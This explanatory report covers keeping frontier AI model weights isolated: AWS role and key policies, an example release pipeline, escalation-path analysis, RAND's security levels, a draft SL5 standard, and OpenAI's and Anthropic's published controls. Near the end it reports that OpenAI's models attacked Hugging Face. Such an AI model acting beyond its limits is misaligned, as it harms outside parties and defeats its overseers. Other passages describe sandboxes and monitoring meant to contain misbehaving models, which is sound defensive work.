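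The rule becomes looser once the server has taken on `release-reader`, because that role and the files are in the same account. Within one account, as AWS (2025) explains, most resources need permission from either the identity's policy or the resource's policy, so "I or R" replaces "I and R". Encryption keys are an exception, because the key's own policy must always allow access. The full condition for the server to read a checkpoint is therefore:

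**Read = Allow(take on the role) ∧ Allow(fetch the files) ∧ Allow(use the key to decrypt)**

Under the looser rule, another role in the weight store can fetch the checkpoint if someone gives it broad permission to read storage, even if the storage's policy does not mention that role. Larkfield can prevent this by denying access in the storage's policy to everyone except a few named roles, and the encryption key provides a second barrier.

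Larkfield could also move the keys to a separate account, so that no administrator of the weight store controls both the files and the keys. AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key* (2026) says that a caller from another account then needs permission in both the key's policy and the caller's own. AWS logs each use in both accounts. Some operations, such as deleting a key, never work across accounts, even if the caller has permission.

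Nobody can work out this formula by hand for every identity in a large company. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes an earlier research tool that automates part of this calculation. It uses a formal model of AWS's decision process to analyse several types of policy together, including the organisation-wide ones.

### A policy for one checkpoint

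The rules below let `serving` read one approved checkpoint. An engineer would remove the comments after the double slashes before giving the policies to AWS.

```
// Trust policy: who may take on release-reader
{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {                      // one identity in production
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/serving" },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole" }

// Permissions: what release-reader can do
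{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",           // read only
  "Resource":                         // files of one checkpoint
    "arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-released/ckpt-7f3a/*" }

{ "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",            // decrypt only
  "Resource":                         // one key
    "arn:aws:kms:us-west-2:444455556666:key/RELEASE-KEY-ID" }
```

The long strings that begin with "arn" are AWS's full names for resources. The first number identifies the production account, and the second identifies the weight store. The asterisk covers all the files in one checkpoint's folder. A new release needs a new folder name here. The release key's own policy, not shown, must also allow `release-reader` to decrypt.

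AWS links the name `serving` to an internal identifier when someone saves the trust policy. If an intruder deletes that identity and creates another with the same name, the new one cannot use the role.

### Following a checkpoint to production

Suppose a training run saves checkpoint 7f3a as several hundred files. As the training program writes each file, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. It lists the hashes in a manifest and then hashes the manifest, so one short string identifies the whole checkpoint. If another program calculated the hashes an hour later, an intruder could change the files first, and the manifest would match the altered versions.

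The training program then requests a signature for the manifest from a key service. Only this program's role may request signatures made with the signing key, but anyone can check them. A valid signature is good evidence that the files came from Larkfield's training system and that nobody has changed them since. It does not rule out sabotage before signing, because poisoned training data or altered training code would still produce a correctly signed checkpoint.

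The program also encrypts the files with a random data key before sending them to the weight store. It has the key service encrypt that data key under the candidate key, a master key for unreleased checkpoints. A registry in the weight store records the manifest's hash, the training run, the code version and the data used. Programs can add entries to the registry, but nobody can edit old ones.

Next, the evaluation servers take on a role that can read this checkpoint. They check the signature and hashes, decrypt the files and run the tests. The registry stores the scores under the checkpoint's hash, because someone could later attach a name such as "latest" to different files. If Larkfield makes a compressed version for cheaper servers, that version has a different hash and needs its own evaluation and approval.

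Two people must then approve the release, and neither can be the person who requested it. They see the hash, the test results and the record of how Larkfield made the checkpoint. The access formula has no term for a second person's agreement, so Larkfield needs a separate approval service. The pipeline has no standing access to the weight store, so once both people approve, the service signs a record of their approval and gives the pipeline a short session with permission to copy only this checkpoint.

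The pipeline copies the encrypted files to the storage area for released models. With the storage service's usual encryption, the pipeline would need permission to decrypt the files to copy them. Larkfield avoids this by encrypting them before upload. The pipeline only has to ask the key service to re-encrypt the small data key, inside the key service, under the release key instead of the candidate key. The pipeline's permission must name both of these master keys, because if it could choose the new one, it could re-encrypt the data key for an outsider.

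Only `serving`, through `release-reader`, can decrypt the released copy. Before loading it, the server checks the approval record, the manifest's signature and every hash. The weights are then unencrypted in the memory of the server and its accelerators, so these steps don't protect them from someone who controls the machine.

### What makes a pipeline tested

Larkfield defines its accounts, roles and networks in code, and a pipeline builds them. An engineer who wants a new role edits a text file, and a colleague reviews the exact change before the pipeline applies it. If an administrator could make the same change through a web page, others might not see it until later.

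Reviewers miss things, so the pipeline also checks policies automatically. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three tests: whether a revised policy grants any new access, whether a policy grants access that the company has ruled out, and whether the policy could make a resource public. AWS (2024) suggests running these checks in the pipeline so that a policy's author can fix any failure before the policy reaches production. Larkfield could rule out read access to the weight store for every role except the few that need it.

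A policy that looks harmless on its own can grant access when combined with others. AWS (2025) introduced a tool that examines all the policies affecting a chosen storage area and lists every user and role in the organisation with access to it. The tool runs daily, so a mistake could go unnoticed for many hours. When it checks for outside access, it does not report access by AWS's own services, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*.

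The next test runs in a staging account, a copy of production where a failure affects no customers. Larkfield would have to add one to its nine accounts. The staging account should contain a small public model, because putting the frontier model there would create another place where its weights need guarding. But a small model may not reveal memory or loading problems that appear only at full size, so some testing has to wait for production.

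A gradual release limits the damage from problems that testing missed. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* lists several methods. A one-box release changes a single server first, and a canary release sends a small share of requests to the new version. In a blue/green release, engineers build a second full set of servers and switch customers over to it.

Between stages, the team waits to see whether errors increase. If they do, the pipeline rolls back to the previous version. AWS's *ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says Amazon prepares for a rollback before every deployment. At Larkfield, this means keeping the previous approved checkpoint ready to load, along with software that can still read it.

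AWS developed these methods mainly to keep services running, and some of them help less against theft. If a new permission exposes the weights for ten minutes, Larkfield can roll it back, but it cannot retrieve a copy that someone made in that time. For permissions, checks before release therefore matter more than fast recovery. A rollback can also restore a policy that Larkfield replaced because it was unsafe, so the company should mark such versions as unusable.

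### Working on the weights without taking a copy

Larkfield's research jobs go through a managed interface, a service that runs approved operations on the weights and returns limited results. A fine-tuning job, for example, writes the new checkpoint to the weight store and sends back only test scores. Another job might measure how strongly certain parts of the model respond to a set of sentences and return a table of averages.

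This works well for familiar operations but less well for new ideas. A researcher may not know in advance which numbers will be interesting, and has to wait for someone to review any new code. If the interface accepts arbitrary programs and returns files of any size, it effectively gives researchers direct access. Larkfield can set aside time for quick reviews and let researchers try their code on a small model first, so they submit fewer faulty jobs for the large one.

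Some work still requires direct access, such as repairing a checkpoint that will not load. AWS recommends using elevated permissions only when a task needs them and auditing their use. At Larkfield, an engineer names the checkpoint, explains the task and requests access for a set time, such as two hours. After two colleagues approve, the approval service issues a session that can read only that checkpoint. The service needs only one general repair role, because AWS lets the caller attach a session policy that narrows the role's permissions for that session.

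Access to the key can be temporary too. AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* describes grants, which let an identity use a key for a limited time without changing the key's main policy. The approval service should withdraw the grant when the task ends. If the engineer's laptop is found to be infected during the task, an administrator can end the session by adding a rule that denies access to all credentials AWS issued before then.

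Emergency access covers the case where the approval service has failed. Most emergencies do not require anyone to read the weights. If a new release gives customers dangerous answers, the on-call team needs to switch production back to the previous checkpoint, and an emergency role with only that permission is enough.

A second emergency role, for repairs that do require the weights, should need two people and trigger an alarm, like the emergency users in the management account. The people who can use the role should not be able to silence the alarm, which should go to staff outside that group. Larkfield should practise the procedure, partly to test the alarm. After each use, it should replace the credentials and review what everyone did.

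People are also tempted to bypass the pipeline in emergencies. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists manual emergency procedures that skip automated steps as a mistake, along with rushing out one change after another. Larkfield can set up an emergency route through the pipeline that shortens the waiting periods but keeps the automatic checks.

### Finding indirect routes

Permissions that each look reasonable may together give an intruder a route to the weights. To find such routes, Larkfield can draw each account as a node and each way of gaining another account's permissions as an arrow. Many of the arrows are roles, but an intruder may also, for example, change code that runs with someone else's permissions or reset someone else's credential. For *TAC*, Hu and Khurshid (2023) searched AWS's documentation on more than 14,000 operations for ways to gain permissions.

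Suppose Larkfield once had a simpler and less secure pipeline. Researchers kept the pipeline's instructions in the same place as their own code, so any researcher could make the pipeline run any command. This put an arrow from research to build. The pipeline used one role for everything, including reading checkpoints, which put an arrow from build to the weight store. It also installed software in training, evaluation and production, all of which could read weights.

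To find everything an intruder could reach from research, Larkfield starts with the set R₀ = {research} and repeatedly follows the arrows:

**Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {b : there is an arrow a → b from some a in Rₙ}**

In words, each round adds every account that an arrow connects to one already in the set. The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. Here are the results for the old pipeline and for two attempts to repair it:

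| Arrows in the diagram | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Round 3 adds | Can research reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | Build | Training, evaluation, production, weight store | Nothing | Yes |
| All except build → weight store | Build | Training, evaluation, production | Weight store | Yes |
| All except research → build | Nothing | | | No |

Research never had a direct connection to the weight store, so checking only for one would have found no problem. Removing the pipeline's permission to read weights would not protect them either, because an intruder who controls the pipeline can install malicious software in the training account and read the weights from there.

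Larkfield has to remove the arrow from research to build, so it moves the pipeline's instructions to a repository that researchers cannot change. It compiles their code in a sandbox without the pipeline's credentials. An operations engineer must approve the result before the pipeline installs it in a protected account. Larkfield should still revoke the pipeline's permission to read weights, because an intruder might get into the build account some other way.

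The diagram shows whether a connection exists, but not how likely it is. A malicious change that fooled the reviewers would restore the connection between research and build. The example also assumes that the job service accepts only reviewed code for the large model. If it accepted unreviewed code, Larkfield's diagram would need an arrow directly from research to training, and the weights would be two steps from research.

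New connections can also appear during an attack, because an intruder who gains permission to edit a trust policy can add themselves to it. Hu and Khurshid's program follows permissions through a configuration, adds the connections those permissions could create, and repeats the search. They tested it against three existing tools on 500 artificial configurations, each containing an escalation route, which is a way for some identity to gain a permission it should not have. The existing tools missed between 12 and 26 percent of the routes, while the new program found them all. It also found the routes in two real companies' configurations, and the other three tools missed both.

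Two real cases are too few to show how often the program would succeed elsewhere. Hu and Khurshid also based their artificial cases partly on the AWS documentation and known attacks they used to build the program, which may have made a perfect score easier to get. The older tools' failures are more informative for Larkfield, because they show that a clean report from one scanner does not rule out a route to the weights.

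### Common weaknesses and their repairs

Many of the arrows in such a diagram come from a few recurring mistakes. One is to trust a whole account when only one identity needs access. AWS's tutorial does this. Its role accepts anyone in the other account who has permission to request it, and a separate rule in that account blocks the analysts. The other account's administrators therefore control who gets access. AWS's *How to use trust policies with IAM roles* warns that "root" in a trust policy means every identity in the account, although a reader might think it means only the account's owner. Larkfield should name the single role that needs access, as its policy for `serving` does.

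Wildcards cause a similar problem. An asterisk in a policy can stand for every operation or every file, including ones that AWS or the company adds later. In Carlos's example, his own policy has a wildcard that would let him delete files, but he can't because the storage's policy allows only reading, writing and a few related operations. The storage's policy also has asterisks, but they are narrower and don't cover deletion.

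An asterisk in a key's policy is more dangerous. If it replaces the caller's name, every identity in every AWS account can use the key, provided the caller's own account allows it and no other rule forbids it. For anything that touches weights, Larkfield can list the operations and callers by name and have the pipeline reject wildcards. Tools for this vary by provider. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have written much about AWS's policy analysis tools but little about Azure.

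When one role can assume another, a user's full access is hard to see because some of it comes through intermediate roles. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) describes a simulated organisation with 250 users and 45 roles, in which a developer who should have access only to development storage gains further access through an unintended link between roles. AWS's one-hour limit on chained sessions does not prevent this, because the developer can repeat the steps. Larkfield should trace each chain that ends at the weight store and cut the links it does not need. It can also have its sign-in system attach a source identity, such as the employee's name, which stays with the session from role to role and appears in the logs.

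A program can also misuse its access without anyone taking it over. Someone who lacks permission to do something can trick a more privileged program into doing it for them, which engineers call the confused deputy problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives the example of a firm that monitors cloud costs for many customers, each of whom has created a role for it. A dishonest customer gives the firm the name of another customer's role, and the firm unwittingly uses that role to fetch the other customer's data.

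The firm can prevent this by assigning each customer an external ID, a unique string. The honest customer's trust policy requires its own ID. If the dishonest customer asks the firm to use the honest customer's role, the firm sends the dishonest customer's ID, and AWS refuses the request. The ID does not have to be secret, because the firm, not the customer, chooses which one to send.

AWS's own services can also become confused deputies. If Larkfield lets AWS's logging service write to a storage area without conditions, a stranger could direct the service to write there on their behalf. Larkfield can prevent this by requiring that the service be acting for one of Larkfield's own accounts, and a resource control policy can apply this condition to a whole group of accounts.

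Larkfield's most likely confused deputy is the evaluation service it built in-house. The service can read unreleased checkpoints, and researchers use it to run tests. If it checks only its own permissions, any researcher can query any checkpoint by typing its name, including one meant for a small team. The service has to check whether the researcher making the request is allowed to use that checkpoint.

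Long-lived keys are credentials that work until someone cancels them. A key that an engineer pasted into a script three years ago may still give access to an account after everyone has forgotten the script. AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023) advises companies to give outside accounts access through roles and never through long-lived keys.

Pipelines that run on another company's service often hold long-lived keys but don't need them. The service can issue a signed token for each run, which AWS exchanges for a temporary credential. AWS stresses that the trust policy should check whom the token is meant for, since a service such as GitHub issues tokens to many customers. Larkfield should also check which repository the run belongs to. Restricting the network from which a program can assume a role is not enough, because it does not control where someone uses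 the credential afterwards.

The pipeline may be the most powerful identity in the company. No engineer at Larkfield can change all nine accounts alone, but a pipeline that builds them can create roles, rewrite policies and install software in every one. Requiring two-party approval for engineers' changes achieves little if one person can change what the pipeline does. AWS's *Policy evaluation guidelines*, which cover temporary access that a customer delegates to others, require especially narrow permissions for services that manage identities, keys, secrets and whole organisations. An infrastructure pipeline uses most of these services.

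Larkfield can divide the pipeline's power by giving it a different role in each account and ensuring that no single run can use them all. A permissions boundary, which caps what a role can do, lets the pipeline create ordinary roles but not administrators. An organisation-wide policy can stop the general pipeline from changing the weight store, its keys or the pipeline's own limits. Those changes go through a second, smaller pipeline that runs rarely and has different reviewers. Hu and Khurshid suggest checking every permission change for new ways to escalate privileges before deployment. Larkfield should run that check under an identity that the pipeline cannot alter, so that an intruder who controls the pipeline cannot switch off the check.

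## What security standards ask for

Larkfield's nine accounts would hinder a criminal with a stolen password more than they would an intelligence service. Developers need a common scale for how much protection a design gives and against whom, and the one in use comes from RAND (2024). By then several AI companies had promised to match their security to the dangers of their models, but according to RAND, their published policies did not yet contain concrete plans for doing so.

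### How RAND built the scale

Each of RAND's five classes of attacker can do everything the weaker classes can. RAND collected methods these attackers might try from published sources and from its 32 experts. A method made the final list of 38 if it had worked against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The list includes ordinary methods, such as exploiting unpatched software, as well as bribing an employee, picking up the faint signals that computers give off, and seizing a building by military force.

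The experts judged how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score describes a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class against an average technology company with only basic security. If a method was meant to defeat a particular defence, the experts assumed the company had that defence. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Each published score is roughly the centre of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average. RAND also rejected claims that an attack was infeasible if known cases proved otherwise.

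The scores then helped to decide where each defence belongs. If s(m, k) is the score of method m for attackers of class k, a defence against m first appears at level L(m):

**L(m) = the smallest k for which s(m, k) > 1**

Eight attack methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes and more than 1 for class 4 or 5. A company that aims only for SL3 can therefore leave out defences against those eight methods. The formula does not account for how defences work together, so RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts.

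### What each level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows the requirements that bear most on isolation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Copies of the weights | Access and interfaces | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Stay inside the company, encrypted where practical | Basic permissions and an access log | Commercial security products |
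| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Only on servers, never on local devices; the company monitors copying | Hardware security keys; a log of every sensitive action | No transfer of weights over public or unencrypted channels |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard; approval from more than one person | A secured cloud network, if the company uses the cloud |
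| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Isolated storage; confidential computing during use | Specialised hardware at every external interface | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation, except for copies in production | Supervised entry for everyone; no back-up route to the encryption keys | A separate network with strictly limited outside connections |

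A company does not meet SL2 if its researchers keep weights on laptops, which Thiergart said still sometimes happened in 2025. One extra copy can defeat much of the protection on the others, because a thief will take whichever copy is least protected. RAND makes the same point about categories of defence, noting that heavy spending on software security does not make up for an unlocked server room.

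SL2 does not cover insiders. At SL3 the company must assume the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a job there or knowledge of a flaw that nobody else has found. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The largest change comes at SL4, where RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. A software limit on how much data a machine can send is no longer enough, because the best state intelligence services may know how to take over the program that enforces it. The company has to build the limit into the hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres.

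In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Models that serve customers are the hardest to secure because they cannot be disconnected from outside networks. RAND recommended developing new devices to guard weights the way special chips already guard cryptographic keys. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, later proposed a national effort to reach that level.

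### What expert judgement can establish

Fourteen of RAND's experts worked at frontier AI companies, and four more used to. Six came from government security work, six from the wider security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. This mix was good for finding attack methods that one team would have missed, but almost half of the experts worked for companies that would have to pay to meet the security levels.

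The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued over details at SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts also disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

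Interviews cannot supply a breach rate either. RAND did not compare how often companies at different levels had lost files, so nobody can say from its study how much safer SL3 is than SL2. The feasibility scores also cover one operation at a time. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success and an attacker made 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent**

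RAND's scores cannot go into this calculation, because a 2 on its scale does not stand for any particular probability.

RAND thought its assessments might be too optimistic, partly because some attack methods are probably not publicly known. The study also assumes that the attackers are foreign spies who want to avoid detection. A developer whose own government is willing to use its power against domestic companies would have a harder task.

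The levels are therefore more useful for finding missing protections than for proving safety. RAND describes them as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

### A draft standard for the highest level

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to turn the top level into detailed requirements. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The acknowledgements name security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, who do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

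The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls.

The draft addresses an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. Unlike RAND's study, it also covers sabotage. It is meant mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research and earns more by using its best model for internal research than by using it to answer customers.

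That choice makes it possible to require an air gap, which means the protected network has no connection to any outside network. Customers can't reach a model inside it, so a company that also sold access to the model would have to keep another copy outside, which a thief could target. The design therefore fits a model that a developer keeps entirely for itself.

The network may join several buildings, including offices. Traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the data. People may use the network only in rooms built like those where governments handle secret intelligence, with shielded walls and no wireless devices, and at least two authorised people have to be present.

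Training data and software still have to come in from outside. The company holds them in a separate staging area while it screens them for material designed to corrupt or hijack its models. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

### Inside the weight enclave

The air-gapped network contains smaller isolated segments called weight enclaves. An enclave holds every system that reads protected weights directly, including those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Researchers' own machines and less dangerous models stay outside it. This resembles Larkfield's plan to let only a few accounts read the weights, but the enclave's boundary is also physical.

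Nothing runs in an enclave unless the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed it. Larkfield's pipeline does something similar for the software it installs. Thiergart and colleagues also want the accelerators themselves to check signatures, including those on the small programs that carry out single mathematical operations. An intruder who took over the host computer still could not run their own code on the chips.

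Even if every program is signed, an intruder might run several approved operations in an unplanned order to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. The draft suggests that the hardware could accept only approved sequences, or that developers could merge many small operations into larger ones and check those. It leaves open whether either approach is practical for training and research.

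Interactive coding is banned in the enclaves. In an interactive session, the computer runs each line as soon as someone types it, so nobody can test and sign the code beforehand. The ban would rule out some of what Larkfield allows. An engineer whose checkpoint will not load could not log in for two hours to try different fixes. They would have to write a repair program, have it tested and signed, run it, and start again if it failed.

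The company must also define which sensitive operations on weights and their keys need two people's authorisation. For operations on weights, one of the two must belong to the small group of most thoroughly vetted custodians. The draft suggests splitting a cryptographic secret between people, so that the rule does not depend on either person's good behaviour. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. They leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5.

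### Where AI-run experiments happen

A protected model that designs experiments has to run inside an enclave because inference reads the weights, but the code it writes does not have to. Under the draft, that code runs with limited privileges on confined physical or virtual machines elsewhere in the air-gapped network. It can run without full human review first, because requiring that review would slow automated research to the speed at which people can read code.

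The model's output still has to cross the enclave's boundary, where a hardware cap limits outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes before its answers leave. Alternatively, the protected model could send out only a high-level plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

This arrangement suits experiments on small models. If an AI agent proposes to fine-tune the protected model or study its internal workings, its code must be tested and signed like anyone else's, then run in the enclave. Research on the most valuable weights would therefore gain less from automation than other research, unless companies could automate the checks too.

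The confined machines must also keep a misbehaving model contained. The authors expect defences against states to help considerably with this, but leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to a later version.

### Training in more than one place

Each enclave must fit in one facility. A company may have enclaves in several places but may not connect them directly by network. Data too large for the outbound cap must travel between sites on encrypted physical media, such as a hand-carried drive.

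A cap on outbound data conflicts with training one model across several sites, which a developer might do because no single site has enough power. In a common arrangement, each site trains its own copy on different data and calculates a gradient, the list of adjustments to make to the weights. The sites then combine their gradients and continue. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so without compression it is about as large as the model, or 5.6 terabytes for a model the size of Kimi K3. A cap low enough to stop a thief from taking the weights would also stop a site from sending an uncompressed gradient.

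Ordinary training combines gradients after every step, which is too often for a courier to carry them. Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning with one gradient exchange a day as a speculative alternative, and they accept that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rule. Compressing gradients or exchanging them less often would reduce the conflict.

The rule exists because it is unclear whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in series. The document lists this as an open question and requests evidence. If such links prove safe enough, a later version could allow enclaves to exchange more data. If not, a developer would have to choose between meeting SL5 and spreading a training run over several sites.

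The restriction affects reinforcement learning even if a company trains at only one site. A company that follows the draft would have to keep the trainer and the inference servers in the same building, because weights pass between them throughout the run.

### How far accounts and roles can go

The table compares requirements from both documents with a cloud design like Larkfield's.

| Requirement | Source | What accounts and roles can do | What needs hardware or physical separation |
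|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only on servers, with managed keys | SL2 | Meet it with a weight store and a key service | Nothing beyond a normal guarded data centre |
| Dedicated machines for weights | SL3 | Reserve certain accounts for this work | Servers that no other customer shares |
| A narrow interface instead of file access | SL3 | Deny researchers read access and send their jobs through one service | Specialised interface hardware, from SL4 |
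| Approval from a second person | SL3 | Issue short sessions only after approval | Two people in the room, in the SL5 draft |
| A limit on outgoing data | SL4 | Block unapproved destinations | A cap built into the hardware |
| Only signed code near the weights | SL5 draft | Let only the pipeline install software | Accelerators that reject unsigned code |
| No outside network | SL5 | Remove routes to the internet | A separate network with its own management systems |
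| One facility per enclave | SL5 draft | Choose the region where files are stored | Control over which building holds each copy |
| Shielding against leaked signals | SL4 | Nothing | Shielded rooms, and shielded racks in the SL5 draft |

Account boundaries work well up to SL3, although that level also requires measures no cloud setting can provide, such as an insider-threat detection programme and testing by an elite outside team. From SL4 onwards, they cannot be the main barrier because they are rules in the cloud provider's software, and RAND's premise at SL4 is that software alone can no longer be trusted at critical points.

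The control plane is another difficulty, because Larkfield's administrators reach it over the internet. Large providers run disconnected clouds for government secrets, so a company could have both accounts and an air gap, but it would also need to move its administrators, sign-in system and pipelines behind the gap.

Roles and separate accounts would still be useful on an air-gapped network, because the air gap doesn't stop one employee with access from reading another's files.

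### Secrets that fit in a conversation

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They found that, unlike weights, insights generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact. An employee can reveal an insight in a brief conversation, or a visitor can read it off a screen.

The insights are worth stealing because they reduce the computing power a rival needs. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a rival two years behind who stole all the missing techniques would need only an eighth as much computing power as before to reach the same performance.

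The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights. Participants rated many of the methods that rely on people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, since people let things slip at conferences and over dinner. A cap on outgoing data gives insights little protection, because a few lines of code fit under almost any cap.

Separating research from training therefore protects the model weights better than it protects the knowledge of how to build the model. A thief who gets into Larkfield's research account may learn enough to build a similar model without accessing the weight store.

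Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people and systems hold a complete technique. Larkfield could split its research account by project and give each team access only to the code it needs. Splitting access this way would conflict with using a single shared code base, which Poolside credits for its speed. At the two highest of the study's five insight levels, a company might also have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. Those restrictions would change the daily lives of many more people than guarding a weight store does.

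The insight levels supplement RAND's weight levels, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

The SL5 draft is stricter and counts AI research and software as protected assets. That is one reason to put ordinary research inside the air gap, but outside the enclaves. The air gap still doesn't prevent researchers from leaving with what they know.

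### What the law requires

Binding law is much less specific. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's security measures for unreleased weights include a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, and limits on which people and software can read them. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

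The main duties in California's SB 53 (2025) apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a required level of security, so a developer could comply with separate cloud accounts, an air-gapped building or something weaker than either, if it describes its approach accurately and follows it.

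## What AI developers say they do

California leaves each large developer to describe its own security, so outsiders learn about these protections mostly from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about how they keep weights apart from everyday work. Neither has released anything as complete as the plan of Larkfield's nine accounts, and a document that detailed would also help an attacker. Both describe finished controls alongside work in progress, so the difference between "have implemented" and "are implementing" matters.

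### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

In June 2024, OpenAI said it trained its models on clusters that ran on Azure, and that it scheduled work on them with Kubernetes, a widely used program for running containers across many machines. This description is now old, and OpenAI warned at the time that the design would change.

OpenAI staff signed in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which can require stronger proof of identity when a login looks risky. Inside the clusters, Kubernetes roles limited what each workload could do. An admission controller, which checks workloads before they start, restricted their privileges and network access. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, a user-space kernel of the kind Larkfield might use for its code sandboxes. Other tasks presumably ran in ordinary containers.

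OpenAI wrote of "a series of research environments" but did not say whether each had its own Azure subscription. It did describe in detail the separation between workloads in a cluster. That separation depends on Kubernetes and the host's kernel as well as on the cloud provider's permissions.

OpenAI's internal service for granting temporary access used GPT-4 to suggest more specific roles for the resource someone was looking for, because people who can't find the right role tend to ask for a broad one. People still checked the requests, because the model might suggest the wrong role.

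OpenAI required several approvals for infrastructure changes. Its pipeline also enforced the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day, so if an intruder altered a network rule by hand, the next run would probably have restored it within hours. OpenAI also had controls for detecting intruders but withheld the details.

### OpenAI's requirements of August 2026

OpenAI announced stricter requirements on 18 August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face. The new requirements deal mainly with models that might misbehave, whereas the 2024 description dealt mainly with people who might steal weights. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had defined the requirements but only begun to put them into effect.

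OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for workloads that run untrusted code, including code written by a model. The rule also covers software that an attacker could compromise through the model output it processes. Larkfield scores its model's code outside the sandbox so that the code cannot change the result. Under OpenAI's rule, the scoring program would need a sandbox too, because a malformed answer might exploit a flaw in it.

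OpenAI also reported adding more controls to keep higher-risk workloads off the internet. It said it had reconfigured its environment to remove shared services that might be vulnerable and to reduce standing privileges. It did not say which services it removed or how many people and programs lost access. It was still working on better security logs and on automated tests in which its own models simulate attacks on the boundaries.

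OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to cyber-related work and to Astra, a model that it had not yet released and thought might have critical hacking abilities. Some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new standard by mid-August, but a significant number of workloads did not and remained paused.

The August requirements do not cover who may read the weights. In a separate statement that month, OpenAI listed enhanced weight protections and encryption among the steps it was taking.

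OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or evaluation in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all such reinforcement learning and evaluation for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A thief can copy a large model's files in minutes, so monitoring on this schedule cannot replace a closed network.

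### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

Anthropic gave a fuller account of weight security when it launched Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls but describes only some of them. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on Anthropic's own scale and does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3.

An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Larkfield's repair procedure works the same way but requires approval from two colleagues.

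Anthropic also allows only approved software to run on its devices (binary allowlisting). Together with monitoring software, this measure blocks less sophisticated malware on staff computers. The draft SL5 standard would apply a similar rule to accelerators.

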